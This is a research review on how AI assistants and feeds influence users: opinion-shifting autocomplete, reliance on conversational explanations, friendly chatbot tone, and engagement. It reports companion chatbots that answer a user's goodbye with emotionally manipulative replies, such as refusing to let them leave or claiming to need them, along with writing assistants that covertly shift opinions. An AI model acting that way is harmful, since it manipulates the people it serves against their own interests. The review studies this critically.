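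The largest uncertainty is how long the effect lasts. Participants in the 2023 experiment typically wrote for about four minutes and gave their opinions in the same sitting. Williams-Ceci's study also measured only short-term effects. Regular use could strengthen the influence or weaken it. Two of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees came to trust the assistant so much that they began accepting sentences without reading them to the end, while three others found it constantly intrusive.

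Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. If the assistant shifted the opinions of 10 in every 100 users, as the favourable assistant did in 2023, 200,000 Pennsylvanians would have to write about the issue while using it. The change would also have to last until election day and affect how they voted. A popular email program could reach that many people, but it could influence only those who wrote about the issue.

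As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, but only partly. Across 20 ratings of the text and its writer, the AI version differed from the person's own paragraph by an average of 10.5 points when the assistant had only a numerical rating to work from, and by 4.8 points when it had a full paragraph to rewrite.

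## Trust and reliance when advice comes from a conversation or from a display

When an AI openly recommends a decision, people can decide how much to trust it, but people who write with autocomplete may not realize they are receiving advice. People might trust advice from a conversation more than advice from a screen of charts, because the AI answers their questions and sounds like a person, but the added trust helps them only when the advice is good.

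*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish *trust*, an attitude towards a system under uncertainty, from *reliance*, the choice to act on its advice. A driver can distrust a satnav and follow it anyway because reading a map takes too long. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *Overreliance* is following incorrect advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice.

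### Explaining a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with a conversation as ways to explain the same AI's advice. (XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing why a model made a prediction.) Each of the 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was correct on seven of the ten. In a pilot, people without its help had been correct about 60% of the time.

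All participants saw the same predictions, but the explanations differed between five groups of 61 or 62 people:

- One group got no explanation.
- One group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts had counted most and what small change would have reversed the prediction.
- One group got the same five explanations from a scripted chat, mostly by clicking buttons.
- One group had a version of that chat that drew attention to the facts they had relied on in their own first decision.
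- One group could question a GPT-4 chat about the explanations in their own words.

After the task, participants rated the AI's reliability, how understandable and predictable it was, and how much they trusted it. According to the paper's abstract, the conversation led to higher trust, but the results show no significant difference between the dashboard and any of the chats. Compared with no explanation, the dashboard and the scripted chats made the AI seem more understandable and predictable. The GPT-4 chat scored slightly below the dashboard on all three scales, though this could be due to chance.

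The researchers measured reliance by what people did with the predictions. The table's columns on switching and keeping cover only cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI.

| Explanation | Final answers that matched the AI | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
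| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat using people's own criteria | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Every kind of explanation made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. The dashboard and the scripted chats did not differ significantly, so putting the same explanations into a conversation changed little except the time people spent. When their own answer was correct and the AI's advice was wrong, users of the GPT-4 chat kept their answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than dashboard users. They were also worse at naming the facts that had mattered most to the AI. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation leaves people thinking they understand more than they do.

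The evidence against the GPT-4 chat has two weaknesses. The researchers added that group in a follow-up outside their registered plan, so its members may have differed from the others. And because the AI was wrong on only three applications, the 11% figure is based on at most three decisions per person.

Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person. If that share is p, then:

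net gain per disagreement = p × share of wrong answers corrected − (1 − p) × share of right answers abandoned

When the AI disagreed with them, dashboard users corrected 50% of their wrong answers and abandoned 71% of their right ones, so the advice breaks even when the AI is right in 59% of disagreements. The break-even point is 56% for the basic scripted chat and 65% for the GPT-4 chat. These break-even points are rough because the published shares are averages over people, not over decisions, but they show that two interfaces can be equally persuasive and still differ in value. People switched to the AI's answer in 57% of disagreements with both the dashboard and the GPT-4 chat, yet the GPT-4 chat needed a more accurate AI to improve people's answers.

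Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 70%, higher than any group's score. Overreliance therefore did little harm in this task, because the AI was more accurate than its users and was not being used to sell them anything. It could do more harm with a shopping assistant whose errors favour a sponsor, especially as debriefing changed few people's decisions in the book experiment.

When participants disagreed with the advice, those who reported more trust were no more accurate overall than those who reported less. They were slightly more likely to accept correct advice, but also slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own. These are only correlations, and much of the pattern may reflect how readily people trust machines in general.

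### A friendly tone and the habit of checking

An agent's persona, as well as its dialogue, could affect reliance. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied the persona in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were right. Some participants, chosen at random, saw neutral answers. The others saw the same answers with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional language and emojis. Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

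The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. The estimated increase was almost identical for right answers (odds ratios of about 2.1 and 1.9) but narrowly missed statistical significance, which is why the researchers emphasize the result for wrong answers. Friendliness probably makes people agree more in general. It had no detectable effect on accuracy or on whether people checked the answer. Six questions also leave no time to form an emotional attachment, which is much more than responding to a friendly tone.

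Whether participants checked was mostly a matter of habit. They most often checked on ordinary websites rather than with AI tools, and 82 participants opened such websites for all six questions while 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. They did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects cancelled out overall.

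The experiment randomly assigned the chatbot's style but not people's trust, which it measured after the task. Someone who looked up all six answers would probably have found a mistake, and might have reported lower trust as a result. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier research had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing some people to watch a chatbot answer easy questions correctly, then counting how often they check its answers to hard ones. That would also test Barnes's prediction about assistant bots.

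People who opened more non-AI websites to check the answers were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. People who more often consulted other AI tools got more answers right, although they may also have differed in other ways.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025), surveyed 173 Americans about their trust in systems they already used. Of these, 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily, while 60 used Google daily and ChatGPT less often. The daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 3.47 in the other group, and also found it more human-like (3.97 versus 3.03). They were more willing to prefer it for being easy, human-like or conversational, even if its information was incorrect or misleading.

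The survey can't show whether seeming human makes people trust a system. People may use ChatGPT daily because they trust it, or they may come to trust it because it has worked well for them. Regular ChatGPT users also rated Google, at 4.17, almost as trustworthy as ChatGPT.

### Useful answers that people hesitate to rely on

People can find a chatbot convenient without wanting to rely on it to make a decision. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people, mostly computer science students, solved problems about a simulated factory. One task was to find the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle. Each participant used a dashboard for two tasks and a GPT-4o chatbot with the same data for the other two.

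Twelve people rated the chatbot more useful, and two preferred the dashboard. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and three the dashboard. But when they needed confidence in the answer, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. Some had asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changed. The chatbot led to clearly better decisions in only one of the four tasks. One author holds a senior position at the company that makes the dashboard.

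In a larger follow-up experiment by the same group, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 134 industrial decision-makers each used one of the two interfaces. The chatbot reduced mental effort and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as tasks became harder. Neither interface consistently improved accuracy, and participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

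Both studies compared the interfaces experimentally, but their evidence on reliance is what people said they would do. In the loan experiment, GPT-4 chat users reported no more trust than dashboard users but abandoned correct answers more often. Stated caution may therefore do little to stop people from relying on an easy answer once it is on the screen.

A written help page might also do as well as a chat. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people a dashboard that explained a deliberately flawed model of bicycle rentals. Some could also ask a chatbot for help, and others had a fixed list of questions and answers. Overall, participants predicted rentals better than the model did, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of help. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage for either,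 and people did not use the help much.

Designers can reduce overreliance, but often by making a system less convenient. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which making people think harder about advice reduced overreliance but took more effort. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they barely support the claim. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, though the effect depended on the wording.

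A company that wants to influence its users has a reason to avoid such measures. If people trust its assistant, they may follow more of its suggestions and check fewer of them, which makes the assistant more useful when it is right and more harmful when it is wrong. Keeping a data display beside the chat could help, because users would get a quick answer and still see the data. Figliè and colleagues recommend this combination but did not test it in their experiment.

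### Changing a feed by clicking or by chatting

Effort also affects how much control people have over recommendations. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) cites earlier research in which control over recommendations made users more satisfied, even when the recommendations were somewhat less accurate. But a settings page or search box does little for someone who is bored with a feed and can't say what they would rather see.

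The prototype, Red-Rec, tries to help such people by starting the exchange itself. After about 20 posts, a button appears. If the user taps it, the assistant describes the feed, noting for example that 75% of it is food and fashion and that the user tends to pause on travel posts. It then offers three or four options to click, such as more travel or a complete surprise, and asks at most one further question. It then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh.

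Xie and Qi tested Red-Rec with 28 people, using feeds in which two or three subjects made up about 80% of the posts. Everyone tried a plain feed and a feed with a search box. The researchers then randomly assigned 14 people to Red-Rec and the other 14 to a chat panel that used the same language model. The chat panel displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for a reply.

| Measure | Plain feed | Search | Open chat | Red-Rec |
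|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects viewed, out of 14 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds until a subject rare in the original feed | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Pleasant surprises, rated out of 7 | 2.86 | 3.64 | 4.31 | 5.72 |
| Effort, rated out of 7 | – | – | 4.52 | 2.74 |
| Sense of control, rated out of 7 | – | – | 4.89 | 5.14 |

Half of the open-chat group, seven people, had not opened the chat within five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. Red-Rec users typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 73 in the open chat. Xie and Qi's explanation is that people find it easier to react to a suggestion than to write a request from scratch. The open chat did not lead people to explore significantly more subjects than the search box did, so being able to converse added little by itself.

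The experiment can't show how much the option buttons contributed, because Red-Rec also started the conversation and described the feed. A fairer test would add the same buttons to the open chat, or to a feed with no assistant. The number of subjects viewed also favours Red-Rec almost automatically, since the system puts new subjects into the feed. Random posts might also have raised that number, whether or not users wanted them.

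With 14 people in each chat group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, of around 1.1 standard deviations. The difference in the number of topics is large enough to be convincing even with so few people. The evidence that Red-Rec did not reduce people's sense of control is much weaker, because the ratings are compatible with anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of a full point. Participants used each system for one short session, so the study can't show whether they would still welcome the assistant after a month. They were aged 19 to 34 and saw a fixed collection of 320 posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform that both authors list as their address.

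Red-Rec users felt more strongly than open-chat users that they were actively exploring and could influence the recommendations (5.43 versus 4.07 out of 7). But the system started the exchange and wrote the options, and in the first round 13 of the 14 users only clicked those options. One user said they would not have thought to ask for "something new" if they had not seen it on a button. This helps when the options serve the user, but a platform could just as easily include a sponsor's subject among them, and people might still feel that the choice was their own.

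## Holding attention with a feed and with a companion chatbot

A platform may want only to keep people using it, without promoting any particular subject. It can do this with a feed, which doesn't need to address anyone. It can also use a *companion chatbot*, which talks with its user as a friend or romantic partner would and can come to seem like someone the user doesn't like to leave.

### How a feed keeps people watching

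A feed relies mainly on predicting which item a person will respond to next. It shows the posts with the best predicted responses first, as Kuaishou does, and each actual response, including a quick swipe away, gives the software more data for the next prediction.

Endless scrolling removes the natural place to stop. New posts load before people reach the bottom of the page, so they never have to decide whether to open the next page. Notifications bring back people who have left. For example, a phone buzzes because a friend has posted something, and tapping the alert opens the app.

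Better prediction alone seems to increase the time people spend on a feed substantially, although the recent figures are company claims. Meta (2025) told investors that its recommendation systems had led to 5% more time on Facebook and 10% more on Threads in the third quarter of 2025. Meta (2026) reported that time on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026 was at least 10% higher than a year earlier, largely because of better recommendations. Video time on Facebook was 9% higher. Neither statement includes a comparison with users whose recommendations stayed the same, and total time also grows when more people join.

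A single change has a much smaller effect. Meta reports that its largest improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. The new model used more of each user's history and made predictions faster. It would take 64 such improvements to raise sessions by 10%. But Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even if each opened it only once a day, 0.15% would mean 3 million extra visits daily. Kuaishou's gain from training for retention was also well under 1%.

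### Answering a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which gives it a chance to change their minds. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) investigates what companion apps do at this point. Nearly a quarter of the users studied on three apps said goodbye before leaving.

The researchers then had a language model pose as a user of six popular apps. After four exchanges with a chatbot, the model sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers collected 200 replies to these messages from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%. These averages give every app equal weight, so they don't show how often a typical user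 gets such a reply.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the experiment and then send it a goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated from 0 to 100 whether they would stop using the app and whether the company should be liable.

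The table shows these results and how often each tactic appeared in the five apps. An asterisk marks a rating that did not differ significantly from the rating for the neutral reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' replies | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 | 58 |
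| Has "one more thing" to say | 5.8% | 98 s | 3.60 | 43* | 64* |
| Refuses to let the user go | 5.0% | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 | 76 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 7.4% | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 | 61* |
| Objects that it is too soon | 12.8% | 43 s | 0.98 | 48* | 66 |
| Needs the user to stay | 7.9% | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 | 76 |

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14-fold. That figure is for messages people sent after replies that made them curious, and it is so high partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost none. The curiosity replies kept people for an extra 82 seconds, and needy replies kept them for an extra 26. If a quarter of conversations ended with a goodbye and an app always answered with the curiosity tactic, it would gain about 20 seconds per conversation on average. Re-ranking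 a feed changed daily use by a similarly small amount.

People who replied did not necessarily enjoy the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. One person answered a plea to stay with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About 43% of participants in these conversations were polite to the chatbot, which suggests that some stayed out of politeness. Anger was linked to more messages but not to more time, probably because angry people sent a short retort and left.

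Neediness looks like a poor tactic for a company. It kept people for less than half as long as curiosity did, and it raised stated intention to quit by 24 points. Curiosity had no detectable effect on that intention or on perceived liability. A company that tested these replies on its users would probably drop the needy ones and keep those that use curiosity, which regulators may find harder to object to. However, the people who gave these ratings had read just one exchange and had no app to quit, so the effects on actual users could be larger or smaller.

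The study doesn't show that companies planned these replies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, a conceptual paper by Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), lists possible causes of harmful behaviour in companions, including commercial incentives, training to increase engagement, and training data that contain the same behaviour. A model trained on fictional romances might well generate objections when a user leaves, even if nobody intended it to.

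A feed can't use this tactic because people close the app without saying goodbye, so the software has nothing to reply to. A notification could contain a needy sentence, but it would arrive after the person had left, and ignoring it wouldn't feel rude. A chatbot's question seems to call for an answer because it is part of a conversation.

The tactic doesn't require a sophisticated model, though. Everyone in the same experimental group received the same fixed sentence, which a scripted character could also have sent. The reply works because it seems to come from someone, whether or not an AI wrote it for that user.

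Feeds can also be costly because of legal risk, which evidently doesn't depend on having a persona. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, reports on the company's results for the third quarter of 2026.

### Four weeks of daily conversation

Finding out whether people become dependent on a chatbot takes more than one session. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also varied the topic, so that some people talked about their lives, some discussed impersonal subjects and others chose freely.

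People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it, so the difference between the two voices is a better measure of a persona's effect. People spent 36 seconds a day more with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, or 11%. The instructions for the engaging voice made the model more expressive in both tone and content, so the trial can't separate their effects.

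Average use hardly changed over the four weeks, so there is no sign that people became more engaged as they got to know the chatbot. But *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, states that participants received $100 for completing the study. Their daily visits therefore don't show how many would have returned unpaid.

On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely, but they socialized slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain both results. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month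 might feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more.

The voices did not make people more dependent than text did. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. This comparison is weaker than comparing the randomly assigned groups directly, because the voices changed how long people talked. Text and voice users with the same daily total may therefore have been different kinds of people.

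People who talked with the chatbot about their lives were slightly lonelier but less dependent on it than people who chose their own topics. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were linked to greater dependence. People can apparently come to rely on a chatbot for everyday help without treating it as a friend.

Most participants showed little attachment. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot before the trial. The results may not apply to people who seek out a companion and talk to it for months.

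### Loneliness and the case for companions

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers say they can't determine whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the correlation.

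Lonely people also turn to feeds. Six in ten respondents said they often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely. Those who coped this way found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people in person. A feed can therefore meet some of the same need as a companion chatbot, at least for a while, without simulating a person.

Companion chatbots probably help some people. Fang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness, and one in which it may have helped prevent suicide. Knox and colleagues note that simple voice agents can assist autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility. In the Gallup survey, nearly half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did.

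Long use of a companion chatbot doesn't prove harm. Fang, Liu and colleagues describe research on video games in which deeply involved players did better socially and emotionally than lonely people who played more casually. A housebound person may have good reasons to talk to a companion for two hours a day, and a rule that treated every extra minute as a sign of harm would count that person as harmed.

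Knox and colleagues suggest comparing a companion both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. By that standard, an app can make its users less lonely and still harm them by making it unpleasant to leave. Flourish's replies show that an app can offer conversation without manipulating users who say goodbye. Companions could even help users leave. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, and Knox and colleagues think such a happy ending might reduce users' distress.

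### Does holding attention require attachment?

Feeds hold the attention of huge audiences without any attachment to the software. In the Gallup survey, 72% of respondents said they scrolled through short-form content online, more than twice the share who had used AI as a companion. A chatbot can also keep people talking when they have no attachment to it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers who studied goodbyes found that the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations.

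Attachment may still matter for a smaller group. Fang, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT, though this may be because people who choose a companion want longer conversations. According to the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

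Users can feel responsible for a companion chatbot. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion, and one user who worried about how the companion would manage if the two could no longer talk. A companion can also stay available indefinitely, whereas human relationships can end when people move away, drift apart or die.

Guilt explained none of the extra time in the experiment on goodbyes. The researchers had doubted it would, because people seldom feel guilty about leaving somebody they met 15 minutes ago. Their results therefore can't rule out a much stronger effect on someone who has confided in a companion for a year. But companion apps lose many of their users over time. Most people who try one probably don't form a bond strong enough to keep them using it.

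### From time spent to influence

When people spend more time with a system, it has more opportunities to influence them, but the extra time doesn't necessarily make each opportunity more effective. Meta's advertising business shows the difference. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta displayed 14% more advertisements than a year earlier, partly because people used its apps more. It also charged 12% more for each one, partly because better matching made advertisements perform better. Together, these increases amount to growth of about 28%, close to the 27% rise in advertising revenue that Meta reported.

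A feed can also change attitudes without holding people for longer. The re-ranking trials slightly reduced hostility with little change in time spent. It seems possible for a chatbot to hold people for longer without changing their attitudes, since the covert assistant in the basic income experiment gained trust without becoming noticeably more persuasive. But that assistant didn't try to be a friend, so the kind of companion Barnes described might be more persuasive. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that a companion may have more influence if it can adapt to its user's personality.

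The ChatGPT trial measured loneliness and dependence but did not test whether heavy users became easier to persuade. The experiment on goodbyes did show that a chatbot can influence one choice, when to stop talking. Influence over other choices may depend more on whether people ask for advice, which many do without wanting a companion. In the Gallup survey, 68% of respondents had asked AI for advice and only 33% had used it as a companion, so at least half of those who asked for advice had never used it as a companion.
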